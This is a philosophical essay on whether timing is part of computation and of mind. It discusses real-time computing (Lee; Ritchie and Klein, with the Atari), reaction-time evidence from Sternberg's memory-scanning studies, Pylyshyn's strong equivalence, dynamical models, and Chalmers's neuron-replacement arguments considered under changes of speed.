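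Durations can also be inputs. Some games use a paddle, a controller whose knob sets how quickly a capacitor charges. The program determines the knob's position by emptying the capacitor and measuring how long it takes to fill. If the program measured this time by counting passes through a loop, a processor twice as fast would count twice as many passes, and the game would respond as if the player had turned the knob.

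### Lee's case against timeless computing

Edward Lee argued in *Absolutely Positively on Time* (2005) that computer science would have to be reinvented before computers could work well inside cars, aircraft and medical devices. Programmers sometimes count the cycles in a critical loop to make it predictable, as Atari's did, but this is nearly impossible on modern processors. Caches and speculative execution, in which a processor starts instructions that may turn out not to be needed, make it very hard to tell how long code will take. Lee also complained that no widely used programming language let programmers specify timing.

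*Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey, describes how time is removed as we move from hardware to software. We replace physical time with a count of computational steps, and we drop the count too if we treat a program purely as a function from inputs to outputs. Physical time matters again when processes run in parallel or when computers have to respond to their surroundings.

Lee criticizes computer scientists for choosing to leave time out and then building everything else on that choice. A C program, for example, does not specify how long anything should take, so one that reports a locked wheel a minute late has still executed correctly. He accepts that engineers manage time in practice, but objects when they treat it as one more resource to save, like memory or power. Using less memory is always better, other things being equal, but an engine doesn't run better if its controller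 fires the spark plugs early.

Lee notes that aircraft manufacturers stockpile electronic parts for a model's entire production run, because they would have to recertify the software if the hardware changed. They could buy newer processors instead if the same program always behaved the same way in every respect that mattered.

This doesn't contradict the claim about the PC and the Mac. Lee agrees that, as computer scientists now use the word, a computation is the same however a machine executes it. But he thinks this notion is the wrong one for machines that interact with physical processes, and proposes that instruction sets should guarantee certain timings as well as results. Software that relied on those timings could then move to any processor with the same guarantees. According to *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026), his forthcoming *Deterministic Concurrency* makes a related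 argument that parallel programs give unpredictable results because of how people choose to model computing, and that running things at the same time doesn't make such results inevitable. The tags in Lingua Franca support this, at least for programs written that way.

### Is timing only an engineering detail?

Ritchie and Klein argue that if a machine's task includes a deadline, explaining how the machine performs the task requires describing whatever enables it to meet the deadline, as well as the abstract procedure it follows. They are criticizing a common view of computational explanation, on which the task is to produce certain outputs from certain inputs, and describing an abstract procedure explains how a machine does it.

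Ritchie and Klein accept that we need an abstract description of the Atari's operations, but they deny that it is sufficient, because the deadline is part of what we are trying to explain. A critic might answer that timing belongs to the implementation. Engineers have to make the Atari quick enough, just as they have to stop it overheating, but on this view the computational explanation is the list of operations. However, the processor's speed and the television's pace are constraints that help to determine what the Atari's task is.

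The critic could still say that the program explains which bits the TIA receives and physics explains when it receives them. This works well for the adding program but is much less natural for the Atari. If we insert a do-nothing instruction just before the program changes the background bits, the program still calculates the same values, but the bits may arrive too late. So a programmer has to add up the cycles to know whether a list of instructions will draw the maze. Complexity theory doesn't supply this information either, as Ritchie and Klein point out, because it concerns how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem.

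A cleverer objection is that we can build the time into the task by asking the machine to compute not just A but the pair (A, T), where T is the time at which it should give A. Since pairs are as abstract as numbers, the task is timeless again. Ritchie and Klein reply that real-time computing is about doing things predictably, and that knowing something should happen at T doesn't explain how a system reliably does it at T.

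Their reply is correct, but it misses an ambiguity in the objection. Suppose A is 20 and T is three o'clock. If T is part of the answer, a machine could print "20, three o'clock" at five o'clock and be right. That task is timeless, but it isn't the original one. If T is instead the time when the machine has to deliver 20, the machine must deliver it at three o'clock to succeed, so the task isn't timeless. The objection does show that a mathematical description can include times and still be abstract, as the list of pairs at the start of this section does, but such a description is true of a machine only if the machine keeps to those times.

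The last objection is that if timing counts as part of a computation because engineers have to attend to it, then cost, size and even beauty should count too. Ritchie and Klein answer that, of these, only timing affects whether the output is correct. An ugly, expensive adding machine still adds, but an automatic landing system has failed if it gives the right figures after the plane has touched down. Their hardest case is size, since some computers have to fit inside other machines. They suspect that such limits matter only because the computer has to interact with those machines accurately and predictably.

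Ritchie and Klein's argument has to rest on correctness. They sometimes seem to suggest that it's enough to show that timing explains the programmers' decisions, but cost explains some of those decisions too. Pac-Man had to fit on a cartridge with four kilobytes of memory because larger cartridges cost more to make, and nobody would include the cartridge's price in a description of the computation. I think the argument from correctness succeeds, because a time belongs to the output itself in a way that a price doesn't. The picture is right or wrong depending on when the console changes the background bits. By contrast, a pacemaker that is too big for the chest is useless, but every pulse it produces might still be right.

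### Rocks and gates again

Ritchie and Klein also think that real-time computing makes some older puzzles less pressing. They say that even if a rock implements every finite-state automaton, it can't replace a plane's automatic landing system.

This is true, but the rock can't land the plane because it has no suitable connection to the instruments or the controls, not because of timing. Putnam's method lets us divide the rock's history into intervals of any length. If an automaton has to spend 18 microseconds in one state and 40 in the next, we can choose intervals so that the rock's states last exactly that long. Chalmers's reply to Putnam also relied on inputs and outputs.

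The same goes for Shagrir's three-voltage gate. Ritchie and Klein argue that there is no ambiguity about which operations count in a real-time system, because an operation either helps to meet a deadline or doesn't. But a deadline only determines when a voltage has to arrive. The gate can deliver its output on time and still compute AND on one grouping of the voltages and OR on the other. On the Atari, a background bit of 1 means a lit patch of the maze and 0 means an unlit one because of how the TIA affects the television. This effect is the kind of wide function Piccinini appeals to, and it would determine what the bits mean even if the timing didn't matter.

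### Does a deadline need a particular medium?

Ritchie and Klein conclude that computations with deadlines are multiply realizable but not medium-independent. They are right about multiple realizability, since the arcade machine and the 2600 play the game at roughly the same pace on very different hardware.

Whether the second part is right depends on what medium independence means. Ritchie and Klein take it to mean that a system carries out a computation as long as its states can vary in enough ways and follow the right rules, whatever the system is made of. That is not enough when the computation has a deadline. Given enough storage, Babbage's Analytical Engine could have worked through every state of Pac-Man, but its wheels could never have kept up with a screen's electron beam. They compare such a computation to an engine's valve lifter, which we define by its function even though anything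 that performs that function will share some structure with a camshaft.

If a process is medium-independent when its description mentions no particular medium, however, a deadline makes no difference. The instruction "Change these four bits between tick 84 and tick 148" doesn't mention silicon, and any medium that is fast and regular enough can carry it out. Deadlines reduce the number of suitable media, but so does the requirement that a medium have enough distinguishable states, which isn't usually seen as a threat to medium independence. Driving a cathode-ray television may be a medium-dependent task, like removing a cork from a bottle, but that is because the task involves a particular physical object, not because it has deadlines.

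An emulator can play the Atari's games on a modern PC by counting the cycles the old processor would have used and working out from them where the beam would have been. Pac-Man then appears in the right place, even though the PC's own steps take quite different times. The emulator has replaced the relative timing of the processor and the beam with counting and order. The PC must still meet one physical deadline, which is to show the player about 60 pictures a second.

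How much timing we have to keep depends partly on where we draw the boundary of the system. If the system is just the console and the television, running both at half speed would keep the ratios between their timings the same, and the maze would look right, though the player would find the game too slow. If the system also includes the player, slowing down only the console and the television changes the ratios within it.

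Campero and colleagues think that Ritchie and Klein's argument is compatible with the general idea of computational functionalism, though not with some definitions of it. They think the argument calls for a richer notion of computational process. A functionalist could adopt one by adding a column for durations to the machine table. A PC and a Mac would then share their computational states only if both matched the durations in that column. The Analytical Engine, which Turing counted as equivalent to other digital computers apart from its speed, might be too slow to share those states.

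## Does the timing of thought belong to the mind or only to its hardware?

A programmer can learn how a machine sums the whole numbers up to 100 by reading its program, but a psychologist studying a person has no program to read and often measures how long the person takes instead. Suppose one machine adds the numbers one at a time and another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. If we then ask both for the sum up to 200, the first will take about twice as long as before and the second hardly any longer. We could therefore tell the two methods apart by timing the machines, without reading their programs.

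This is a problem for the timing caveat, because the durations it excludes are some of the best evidence about which computations human minds perform.

### Sternberg's digits

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, used reaction times to study how people search their memory. Eight students saw lists of one to six different digits, with each digit shown on its own for 1.2 seconds. Just over two seconds after each list, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the digit was in the list and another if it wasn't. Students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials.

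The average reaction time rose in almost a perfectly straight line as the list got longer. If s is the number of digits in memory, the line was roughly:

time in milliseconds = 397 + 38s

An answer took about 435 milliseconds with one digit in memory and 625 with six. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, spending about 38 milliseconds on each. The other 397 milliseconds cover everything that doesn't depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and moving the arm. Someone with slower arms would take longer to answer at every list length, but each extra digit would add the same amount of time.

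Sternberg also inferred that people keep scanning after they find a match. If they stopped, a list of s digits would take s comparisons when the test digit wasn't on it, but only (s + 1)/2 on average when it was. With six digits, that is 6 comparisons against 3.5. Response time would then rise half as steeply with list length for "yes" answers as for "no" answers. But for lists of two to six digits, the two slopes differed by only about 3 milliseconds per digit, which could easily be chance. He pointed out that scanning the whole list could save time if checking for a match were slow and interrupted the scan, because people would then need to check only once, at the end.

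In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of digits in mind for 180 trials, and the slope was again about 38 milliseconds. The students in both experiments reported silently repeating the digits. But the scan was about four times as fast as anyone can silently say digits, so Sternberg concluded that the repetition was a separate process.

### One at a time or all at once?

Sternberg calculated the largest increase in response time that longer lists could produce if people compared the test digit with all the remembered digits at once, with each comparison independent of the others. The increase he had observed was larger. If parallel comparisons all took the same time, the length of the list wouldn't matter and the line would be flat. If their durations vary, people can't answer until the slowest one finishes, so longer lists take longer. The highest number in a roll of dice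 follows a similar pattern. It averages 3.5 for one die, 4.5 for two, 5.0 for three and 5.6 for six, so each extra die adds less than the one before.

However, this excludes only comparisons that don't slow one another down, as Townsend (1990) explains in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*. Suppose the brain can compare one digit in 38 milliseconds at full capacity, and shares that capacity equally among the digits on the list. With s digits, each comparison runs at 1/s of full speed, so they all finish after 38 × s milliseconds, which gives the same line that a serial scan would.

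Real comparisons wouldn't all take the same time, but later theorems show that broad classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent even when durations vary. Townsend therefore treats a rising straight line primarily as evidence that capacity is limited. A flat line can be much stronger evidence, since under certain conditions it indicates parallel processing.

A better test is to slow down two parts of a task separately. Suppose each part takes 100 milliseconds, and we can slow either by 50 milliseconds without affecting the other. The total times would be as follows.

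| | One part after the other | Both parts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Neither slowed | 200 ms | 100 ms |
| Only the first slowed | 250 ms | 150 ms |
| Only the second slowed | 250 ms | 150 ms |
| Both slowed | 300 ms | 150 ms |

The test depends on finding two ways of making a task harder that affect different parts of it. If the parts run one after the other, the two delays add up. If they run at once and the person has to finish both before answering, the second delay adds no time. It may add some when durations vary, but Townsend and others have proved that the combined delay is still less than the sum for independent parallel processes of this kind.

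According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, Sternberg reviewed the evidence in 2016 and concluded that a serial scan of the whole list was still the best explanation. He was assessing his own theory, and a straight-line increase in response time with list length can't establish it alone. But supporters of serial and parallel explanations both accept that the right pattern of response times could distinguish a serial process from a parallel one that gives the same answers.

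### The same algorithm on the same operations

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence between a computer model and a person. The model is weakly equivalent if it computes the same function as the person. It is strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm on the same functional architecture, which is the set of basic operations and resources available to the system.

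Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, argued that the algorithm and the architecture can't be separated, because every algorithm presupposes some basic operations. Some algorithms need to retrieve an item by name. Turing's original machine can't execute them directly, because it stores its symbols on a tape and has to move along it to find anything. It can imitate retrieval by name with a series of simpler steps, but then the algorithm runs on the imitated architecture, and the time each retrieval takes may depend on how far away the item is.

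By this standard, whether the PC and the Mac are strongly equivalent depends on which operations count as basic. If machine instructions are basic, the two computers differ even on the simple adding program. If C's operations are basic, a simple compiler can make the computers match. Engineers can choose whichever level suits them, but psychologists have to find out which operations are basic for people.

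For Pylyshyn, an operation is basic only if the person goes through no further representational states while carrying it out. Psychologists look for such hidden states by asking people to think aloud, recording their eye movements, or studying their mistakes. To explain children's subtraction errors that had looked like random slips, researchers had to suppose a large number of very detailed rules. Reaction times are also evidence, because a process usually takes longer when an input requires more hidden steps. Pylyshyn used the term "complexity equivalence" for two processes whose number of steps varies with the input in the same way. He also required that basic operations not change with what a person wants or believes, since otherwise they would themselves need a psychological explanation.

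This gives functionalists a principled way to choose the level of detail at which to compare two minds, although Pylyshyn admitted that these tests can never rule out smaller steps. The standard is also demanding, because if an octopus has different basic operations from ours, its mental processes can't be strongly equivalent to ours at that level, even if they produce the same results.

### Evidence of a state or part of it?

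Reaction times help to show whether a model is strongly equivalent to a person. As Weiskopf (2004) explains in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, Pylyshyn nevertheless denied that a cognitive model has to generate reaction times, or that they directly measure how long mental processes take. He treated them as a tool for choosing between algorithms, on the assumption that an algorithm with more steps takes proportionately longer.

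On this view, each particular mental event has a duration, but the kind of event it belongs to does not. Suppose every possible creature took exactly two seconds to divide 256 by 16 in its head. According to Weiskopf, the two seconds would still be a property of whatever physical processes carried out the division, not of the mental process of dividing.

If everything in Sternberg's experiment happened a thousand times more slowly, each extra digit would add 38 seconds, and the rest of the task would take about six and a half minutes. Response time would still rise in a straight line with the number of digits, and a psychologist would draw the same conclusions. So the inference relies on the ratios between durations, which no uniform change of speed would alter.

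A person could scan the digits one at a time but make each comparison faster when the list is longer, so that every scan takes 100 milliseconds in total. Response times would then not rise with list length, and a psychologist might infer a parallel search, although the comparisons occurred one after another. The states and their order would be as Sternberg supposed, and only the evidence for them would have disappeared. This is a good reason to think that the times are evidence of the process and not part of it.

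*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that processing times can't favour one computational model over another unless kinds of computational state correlate with kinds of brain state. In the scanning experiment, for example, if the brain made each comparison in a completely different way, we would have no reason to expect comparisons to take similar times. This threatens the idea that psychologists can study the mind's program while ignoring the brain. The argument is compatible with multiple realizability, since the correlation could hold among human beings and fail for octopuses or computers.

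Miłkowski draws a stronger conclusion from the same practice. Cognitive scientists use timing to decide which computation a brain implements, so he thinks a theory of implementation should include it, and he criticizes Chalmers's theory for leaving it out. He cites experiments on mental rotation, in which people take longer to judge whether two drawings show the same object when the difference in viewing angle is larger. Many psychologists have inferred that people rotate a mental image. Miłkowski wants a description with two parts, an abstract specification of the computation and a blueprint of the mechanism that carries it out. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had done something similar in 1972, when they described both the abstract capacities and the timing of their model of human problem-solving.

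Chalmers replied that the specification of a Turing machine also leaves timing open, so if that omission were a defect in an account of computation, it would be a defect in the standard account too. This seems right as a defence of his definition. Psychologists can use facts about a mechanism to discover its computation without making those facts part of the computation. They would still need Miłkowski's blueprint to predict a reaction time. Miłkowski doesn't claim that timeless models make computational explanation impossible, and he thinks critics who do are confusing the formal model with its implementation.

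### Fingers and equations

Timothy van Gelder and Robert Port, two critics of timeless models, argued in 1995 that computational models of the mind leave out the fact that cognitive processes "always unfold in real time". They preferred dynamical models, which describe a system by quantities that change continuously according to a rule, such as a differential equation.

The psychologist Scott Kelso asked people to wag both index fingers in time with a metronome. At slow speeds, people can either move their fingers in phase, so that both go in and out together, or alternate them in anti-phase. Above a certain speed, those who are alternating suddenly switch to moving in phase. In the model that Kelso developed with Hermann Haken and Herbert Bunz, φ is the phase difference between the fingers, which is 0 in phase and π in anti-phase. It changes at the rate

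dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive and the ratio b/a falls as the metronome speeds up. Suppose alternating fingers stray from anti-phase by a small amount ε, so that φ = π + ε. The equation gives a rate of change of about (a − 4b)ε. If 4b is greater than a, the error shrinks and the fingers keep alternating. Once 4b falls below a, the error grows and the pattern collapses. Near the in-phase pattern the rate is about −(a + 4b)ε, so errors there always shrink.

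Nothing in this model corresponds to an instruction to switch. Whether the pattern changes depends on how fast the fingers are moving, and an ordered list of states would omit that speed. Dynamicists hope to explain much more of cognition this way.

Weiskopf finds two claims in van Gelder and Port's argument. The first is that a cognitive system passes through a continuum of cognitive states, with a new one at practically every instant. Physical states change continuously, as chemicals spread between neurons and muscle fibres contract. But the same kind of cognitive state could last through many of these changes, just as the PC keeps holding 12 while its electrons move. Van Gelder and Port grant that long division may consist of discrete steps, but say that playing tennis seems to require a continuum of states. Weiskopf answers that players need only make distinctions fine enough to hit the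 ball. He adds that nerve cells send signals over long distances in all-or-nothing pulses, partly because fine gradations would be lost on the way.

The other claim is that it matters how long a system spends in each state. Weiskopf accepts that it matters to the organism. A listener who can't understand one sentence before the next arrives will soon be lost. But he denies that psychologists have to classify an organism's states by everything that matters to its success. To predict times, they can add assumptions about how long each basic operation takes.

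Dynamicists complain that psychologists can adjust these timing assumptions to fit any result. Weiskopf replies that other experiments constrain them, since the same operation should take a similar time in different tasks. Facts about the brain also constrain them. If a neural process takes at least 10 milliseconds and a person answers in one second, the answer can't depend on more than 100 such processes in a row. Newell called this kind of limit the real-time constraint. Dynamical models may also need adjustable times. Decision Field Theory, which van Gelder presented as a leading example, includes a number h for how long people spend on one pair of possible consequences before they consider another, and its designers chose the value of h by fitting the model to the data.

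Weiskopf also warns that if mental states depended on fine details of timing, two people would hardly ever share one, and psychology would become little better than "mathematical biography". This is a good argument against defining states to the millisecond. It is less effective against broad time limits, which many people could meet. For example, a theory could require that someone understand a short sentence within a few seconds without requiring any two people to do it at the same speed.

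### Time inside the computation

The philosopher Andy Clark gave timing a larger role in *Time and Mind* (1998). According to Ritchie and Klein, he held that timing matters a great deal to physical computation, but only because it limits which physical processes can implement an abstract one. Weiskopf quotes Clark's more specific suggestion that rhythms in the brain might themselves serve as symbols. For example, if one group of neurons responds to red and another to square, the brain could represent a red square by making the two groups fire in step. Someone who recorded only how often each neuron fired would miss that the redness and the squareness belong to the same object.

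But this wouldn't make timing part of that computational state in every machine. A computer could store the same information as a pair of numbers, much as an emulator can replace the timing of an Atari's instructions with a count of cycles. The rhythm would play the same role in the brain as a voltage does in the PC. Weiskopf expects dynamicists to reject Clark's suggestion because it still leaves timing at the level of implementation.

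Chris Eliasmith has tried to include time in the computational description itself. In his later work he borrows equations from control theory, which engineers use to design systems such as autopilots, and treats their variables as quantities that groups of neurons represent. He can then specify how quickly a represented quantity should change without saying what the neurons are made of. His approach therefore avoids the assumption, which van Gelder and Port share with some of their opponents, that a computational description can't include real time.

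Ritchie and Klein reject the same assumption in their argument about computers that must meet deadlines. If the brain is a real-time computer, then van Gelder and Port's point about time supports a different kind of computational explanation and gives no reason to abandon computation. Ritchie and Klein think an account of the mind without timing would be about as useful as the rules of Pac-Man are for explaining how the Atari draws the maze.

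This is persuasive for catching a ball or following a conversation, where a correct response at the wrong time is a failure. It is less persuasive for working out a proof or remembering a holiday, which usually have no deadline. Even a strict deadline may not determine how long each mental state lasts. Suppose a player has to see a ball, predict its path and start to move within 400 milliseconds. She could spend 100 or 200 milliseconds on the prediction and still catch the ball, provided the three stages together stayed within the limit. The task limits the total time, so a functionalist who wants to include deadlines has to attach them to whole sequences of states as well as, or instead of, single states.

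### Fast thinking

Daniel Dennett argued in *Fast Thinking* (1987) that speed is essential to intelligence. He was replying to Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program by hand. That person would be enormously slower than a Chinese speaker. Dennett thought this mattered because a creature that can't keep up with relevant changes around it isn't intelligent in practice, however complicated its internal processes are. He suggested that the brain's physical powers might be important because they let it run the right processes quickly enough. The brain's material would then matter for speed but have no further power to produce understanding.

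The argument is plausible if intelligence is an ability to cope with the world, because intelligence then depends on how fast a creature thinks relative to its surroundings. A very slow thinker might cope well where predators, food and other thinkers were equally slow, so even on this view intelligence requires no particular speed of thought.

It is harder to show that timing matters to the identity of single mental states than to show that it matters to intelligence. Suppose a thinker a thousand times slower than us is standing in a road and concludes that a car is coming long after the car has hit it. We would naturally say that it formed the right belief too late. A functionalist could object that a belief about an approaching car is partly defined by its tendency to get the believer out of the way, which a state that always came too late would lack. But the thinker's conclusion could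 still combine with its other beliefs and desires in the usual way, and would save it from a sufficiently slow car. On that description, the thinker is too slow to avoid ordinary traffic, but this is not yet a reason to deny that it has beliefs.

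## If the computation is preserved, is the mind preserved, even at another speed?

A slow thinker can have beliefs if a belief is just a state with the right causes and effects. It is harder to say whether such a thinker would feel anything, and for how long. Chalmers argues that the right computation guarantees both beliefs and feelings. His argument begins with causal topology, the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how their connections work. A system has such a pattern at many levels of detail. For minds, he chooses a level fine enough to determine behaviour, which in the brain is probably the level of neurons or somewhat above it.

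Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if every change that preserves a system's causal topology also preserves the property. Most properties aren't organisational invariants. Flying isn't one, because an aeroplane can keep its causal topology while it sits on the ground. Digestion isn't one either. If we gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, the stomach would eventually stop breaking down food. But Chalmers thinks most mental properties would survive any change that preserves causal topology.

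If so, the right computation is enough for a mind. We can describe a causal topology as a combinatorial-state automaton, an abstract machine whose state has separate parts, and anything that implements the automaton has that topology. This would explain how a simulated mind could be a real mind even though a simulated hurricane isn't a real one. A hurricane has to contain wind, so a computer can reproduce its causal topology without producing a hurricane.

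### Beliefs and causal roles

Chalmers begins with psychological properties, such as believing, learning and perceiving. He follows the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, who held that these properties consist in causal roles. Two systems with the same causal topology have the same pattern of causes and effects, so they have the same psychological properties.

Chalmers makes an exception for mental states that depend partly on the environment. Nobody can know something false, so a thinker that moves to a place where one of its beliefs is false loses that piece of knowledge without any internal change. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) gives the example of a new cell-for-cell duplicate of someone who remembers his bar mitzvah. The duplicate can't remember having a bar mitzvah, because he never had one. Chalmers therefore claims only that causal topology contributes as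 much to such states as a brain does.

Whether this argument lets us set timing aside depends on what a causal role includes. Block illustrates Lewis's method with a toy theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. To define pain, we replace the words "pain" and "worry" with "one state" and "another state". Someone is in pain if they are in a state that skin damage causes and that causes both the cry and another state, which wrinkles the brow.

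Like a machine table, the toy theory contains no durations, but the method doesn't exclude them. If a theory included the claim that pain makes people withdraw a hand within a second, the definition of pain would include that time limit. Block doesn't apply the method to timing himself, so this is an inference from it.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Phenomenal properties concern what it is like to be in a state. Chalmers doubts that causal roles can define them, so he needs a different argument to show that they are organisational invariants.

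Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines replacing the neurons in his brain with silicon chips, one at a time, until the whole brain is silicon. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) Each chip receives the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron it replaced and sends out the same signals in response. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, a digital connection joins their chips directly.

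If the silicon brain has no experiences, then experience must either vanish suddenly at some point in the series or gradually fade. Chalmers thinks a sudden loss would require an arbitrary break in the laws of nature, since replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, could destroy an entire field of experience.

Chalmers describes Joe to show what fading would involve. Joe is halfway through the series and is watching a basketball game. He says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, and he may complain about the noise and his throbbing headache. In fact he sees tepid pink and murky brown, hears a distant rumble and feels only a slight twinge. His reasoning works normally, but he is wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very implausible.

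The "dancing qualia" argument also applies to systems that both have experiences, but different ones. Chalmers's shorter version of it has these steps:

1. Suppose two systems with the same causal topology can have different experiences, because one is made of neurons and the other of silicon.
2. We could turn the first into the second by replacing a few neurons at a time, without changing the causal topology.
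3. So somewhere in the series there are two systems, N and S, that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. (If we divide the series into twenty equal stretches, at least one must change the experience, or its two ends would match.)
4. We can install S's silicon circuit in N beside the neural circuit that does the same job, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch turns N into a version of S, so the experience changes, perhaps from bright red to bright blue.
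5. The causal topology stays the same, so flipping the switch makes no difference to what N says, does or is disposed to do. N can't notice the change.
6. But if a person's experience changes, the person can potentially notice, in a way that makes some causal difference.
7. Steps 5 and 6 conflict, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Chalmers concludes that, by a law of nature, the right organisation always brings the experience with it in our world. His arguments are meant to make this law plausible, and he does not claim that they prove it. He allows that a system with our organisation but no experience is logically possible, as a world without relativity is. One can accept the law without believing that an experience is identical to a computational state.

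### Could experience change without anyone noticing?

Searle imagines a patient who goes blind during a similar operation. The patient wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that if the causal topology hasn't changed, nothing in the brain could account for this new desire. This reply answers Searle, but not someone who thinks that the patient, like Joe, would keep the same desires and beliefs while his experience faded.

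*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports Block's 2023 objection that something is wrong with Joe, because the processes he uses to examine his own experience are misfiring. Chalmers had considered Joe healthy because his brain is functionally the same as a healthy one. But the dispute is about whether functional sameness is enough, so the argument can't assume it. Mogensen agrees, though he thinks the argument may be repairable, since something bizarre is clearly happening in Joe's case.

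Mogensen also questions one of Chalmers's reasons for rejecting a sudden loss, which was that it would be bizarre for experience to blink on and off as someone switched between a neuron and its chip. Ordinary experience may already consist of separate frames, and we wouldn't notice the gaps between them because we would have no experience during them. The dancing qualia argument avoids this problem because N is conscious throughout. Even so, Chalmers has since come to think that the fading qualia argument is stronger.

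Mogensen suggests that experience might neither fade nor stop suddenly. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity, because there is no exact amount of neural tissue that a brain must contain. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience or none at all, but he has no dim experience to be mistaken about.

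This gives people who think experience requires neural tissue a consistent way to resist the argument, but it gives no reason to think they are right. They also have to accept that there might be no fact about whether someone is having a vivid experience or no experience at all. Mogensen calls his assumptions plausible but controversial.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents a simpler version of the argument, in which replacing one neuron makes no difference to experience, so replacing all of them makes none. Vagueness is a more obvious problem for this version, because the same reasoning would show that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap of sand. Chalmers denies that he argues this way. He allows, at least for the sake of argument, that one replacement could take a system from the faintest experience to none.

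### Could the chips exist?

Rosa Cao rejects step 2. According to Campero and colleagues, she holds that a neuron's response to chemicals varies from place to place and depends on the neuron's history, and that the neuron constantly changes its own connections. A replacement would have to do all this too, and Cao thinks the laws of nature may prevent other materials from doing it, however good our technology becomes.

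Mogensen points out that Chalmers's principle is conditional: if a silicon system with the brain's fine-grained organisation is possible, it will have the same experiences. Cao's objection therefore doesn't refute the principle. But if she is right, the principle might not apply to any silicon machine, which would make it useless for comparing brains with computers.

Even if the chips could exist, a separate chip for each neuron is very different from a program running on a PC. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a version closer to such a program. Tiny robots in the brain relay signals to and from software that simulates the neurons. When two connected neurons have both been replaced, the software also simulates the connection between them. Supporters of integrated information theory would expect the person's experience to fade as this happened.

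### A chip that answers late

Suppose a neuron C fires only if signals from two other neurons, A and B, reach it within 5 milliseconds of each other. If a chip replaces A and sends the right signal 20 milliseconds late, C doesn't fire, and the neurons that depend on C may not fire either. The chip has given the correct output for its input, but it has changed the pattern of interaction. Chalmers's argument therefore requires each chip to match its neuron's delay closely enough for its neighbours to respond as before, although he doesn't say so.

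The simulated neurons have the same deadlines. The software has to keep up with the living neurons as long as any remain, and after that it still has to keep up with the eyes and muscles.

The replacement arguments hold local timing fixed and compare systems at the same moments. Chalmers requires two systems with the same organisation to be in corresponding states "at the time in question", because otherwise his sleeping twin would count as sharing his organisation. At most, the arguments show that experience would survive a change of material if the brain kept running at its normal speed.

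Chalmers's principle seems to go further. His definition of functional organisation, like his account of implementation, specifies how the states of the parts depend on earlier states and inputs, but not how long anything takes. He also lists changes that preserve causal topology: moving the system, stretching or shrinking it, replacing small parts, replacing the connections between parts, and any other change that doesn't alter the pattern of interaction. He doesn't mention changing its speed. A uniform slowdown preserves every dependency in his definition, so we can infer that it belongs under the last item, but the replacement arguments don't support adding it.

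If we stretched a brain to double every distance in it, signals would take twice as long to travel, but each neuron would respond as quickly as before. Some signals that used to arrive together might then arrive at different times. Stretching is therefore harmless only if we speed up the signals to compensate, or if the extra delays don't change how any part responds.

### Slowing everything down

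If a silicon brain, its body and its surroundings all ran at a thousandth of normal speed, the same states would still occur in the same order. These include the states in which the person judges how long a tune lasted or complains that a headache has gone on all morning.

We can extend the dancing qualia argument to the dial, although Chalmers doesn't do so. If turning the dial changed the person's experience from red to blue, or dimmed the headache, she couldn't notice. Anyone who finds this absurd when we flip a switch should probably find it absurd here too.

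However, the dial, unlike the switch, changes how long the experience lasts, and a difference in length can be real even if the person can't detect it. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, imagines a mind in constant pain with almost no memory. In one case it exists for one second, and in another for two. We can pair each moment t in the shorter life with the moment 2t in the longer one, and the mind could never tell which of the paired moments it was in. But the longer life seems worse, because the pain lasts twice as long.

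Someone who measures experience in computational steps could reply that, at a fixed speed, the longer life contains twice as many steps. But the example still shows that two experiences can be indistinguishable from moment to moment and yet differ in amount. The dial argument is therefore better evidence that slowing the computation preserves the kind of experience than that it preserves the amount.

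If we slow the brain and body but not their surroundings, the kind of experience will change too. Mogensen notes that people can see a light flicker at up to about 60 flashes a second. If we slowed the brain and eyes a thousandfold, a light that flashed once every 15 seconds would presumably look steady. Relative to the slowed brain, a three-second sentence would last only 3 milliseconds, and a full day about 86 seconds.

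The slowed brain would still follow the same rules, but these inputs would take it through different states. Chalmers's principle doesn't imply that its experiences would match ours, because the principle applies only to systems in corresponding states. To make the states correspond again, we would have to slow the inputs too, for example by playing recordings to the brain at a thousandth of their normal speed.

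The same may be true of how fast time seems to pass. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen describes a theory that this happens because thoughts speed up relative to outside events. On that theory, someone whose brain suddenly slowed would feel that the world was racing, but if the world slowed by the same factor, she would feel nothing unusual.

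### A billion people with radios

In Block's best-known thought experiment, a billion people in China control an artificial body for an hour by two-way radio. Satellites display a symbol for the system's current state. Each person carries out one line of a machine table that describes you. When a certain symbol is displayed and a certain input arrives, that person sends an output and changes the symbol. According to the simple functionalism that Block was criticising, the whole system would have your mental states. He saw reason to doubt that it would feel anything.

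Block considers the objection that this system would be too slow to notice ordinary events or hold a conversation with us. He asks us to imagine creatures who seem almost inanimate until we watch time-lapse films of them and see them talking, saying that they can understand us only by watching slow-motion films of us. He thinks that treating time scale as all-important would be crude behaviourism. Block is a critic of functionalism, but here he defends its exception for timing. His doubt about the population would remain even if it worked at normal speed. But a time-lapse film shows only behaviour, so it gives us a better reason to think that slow creatures are intelligent than to think that they have feelings.

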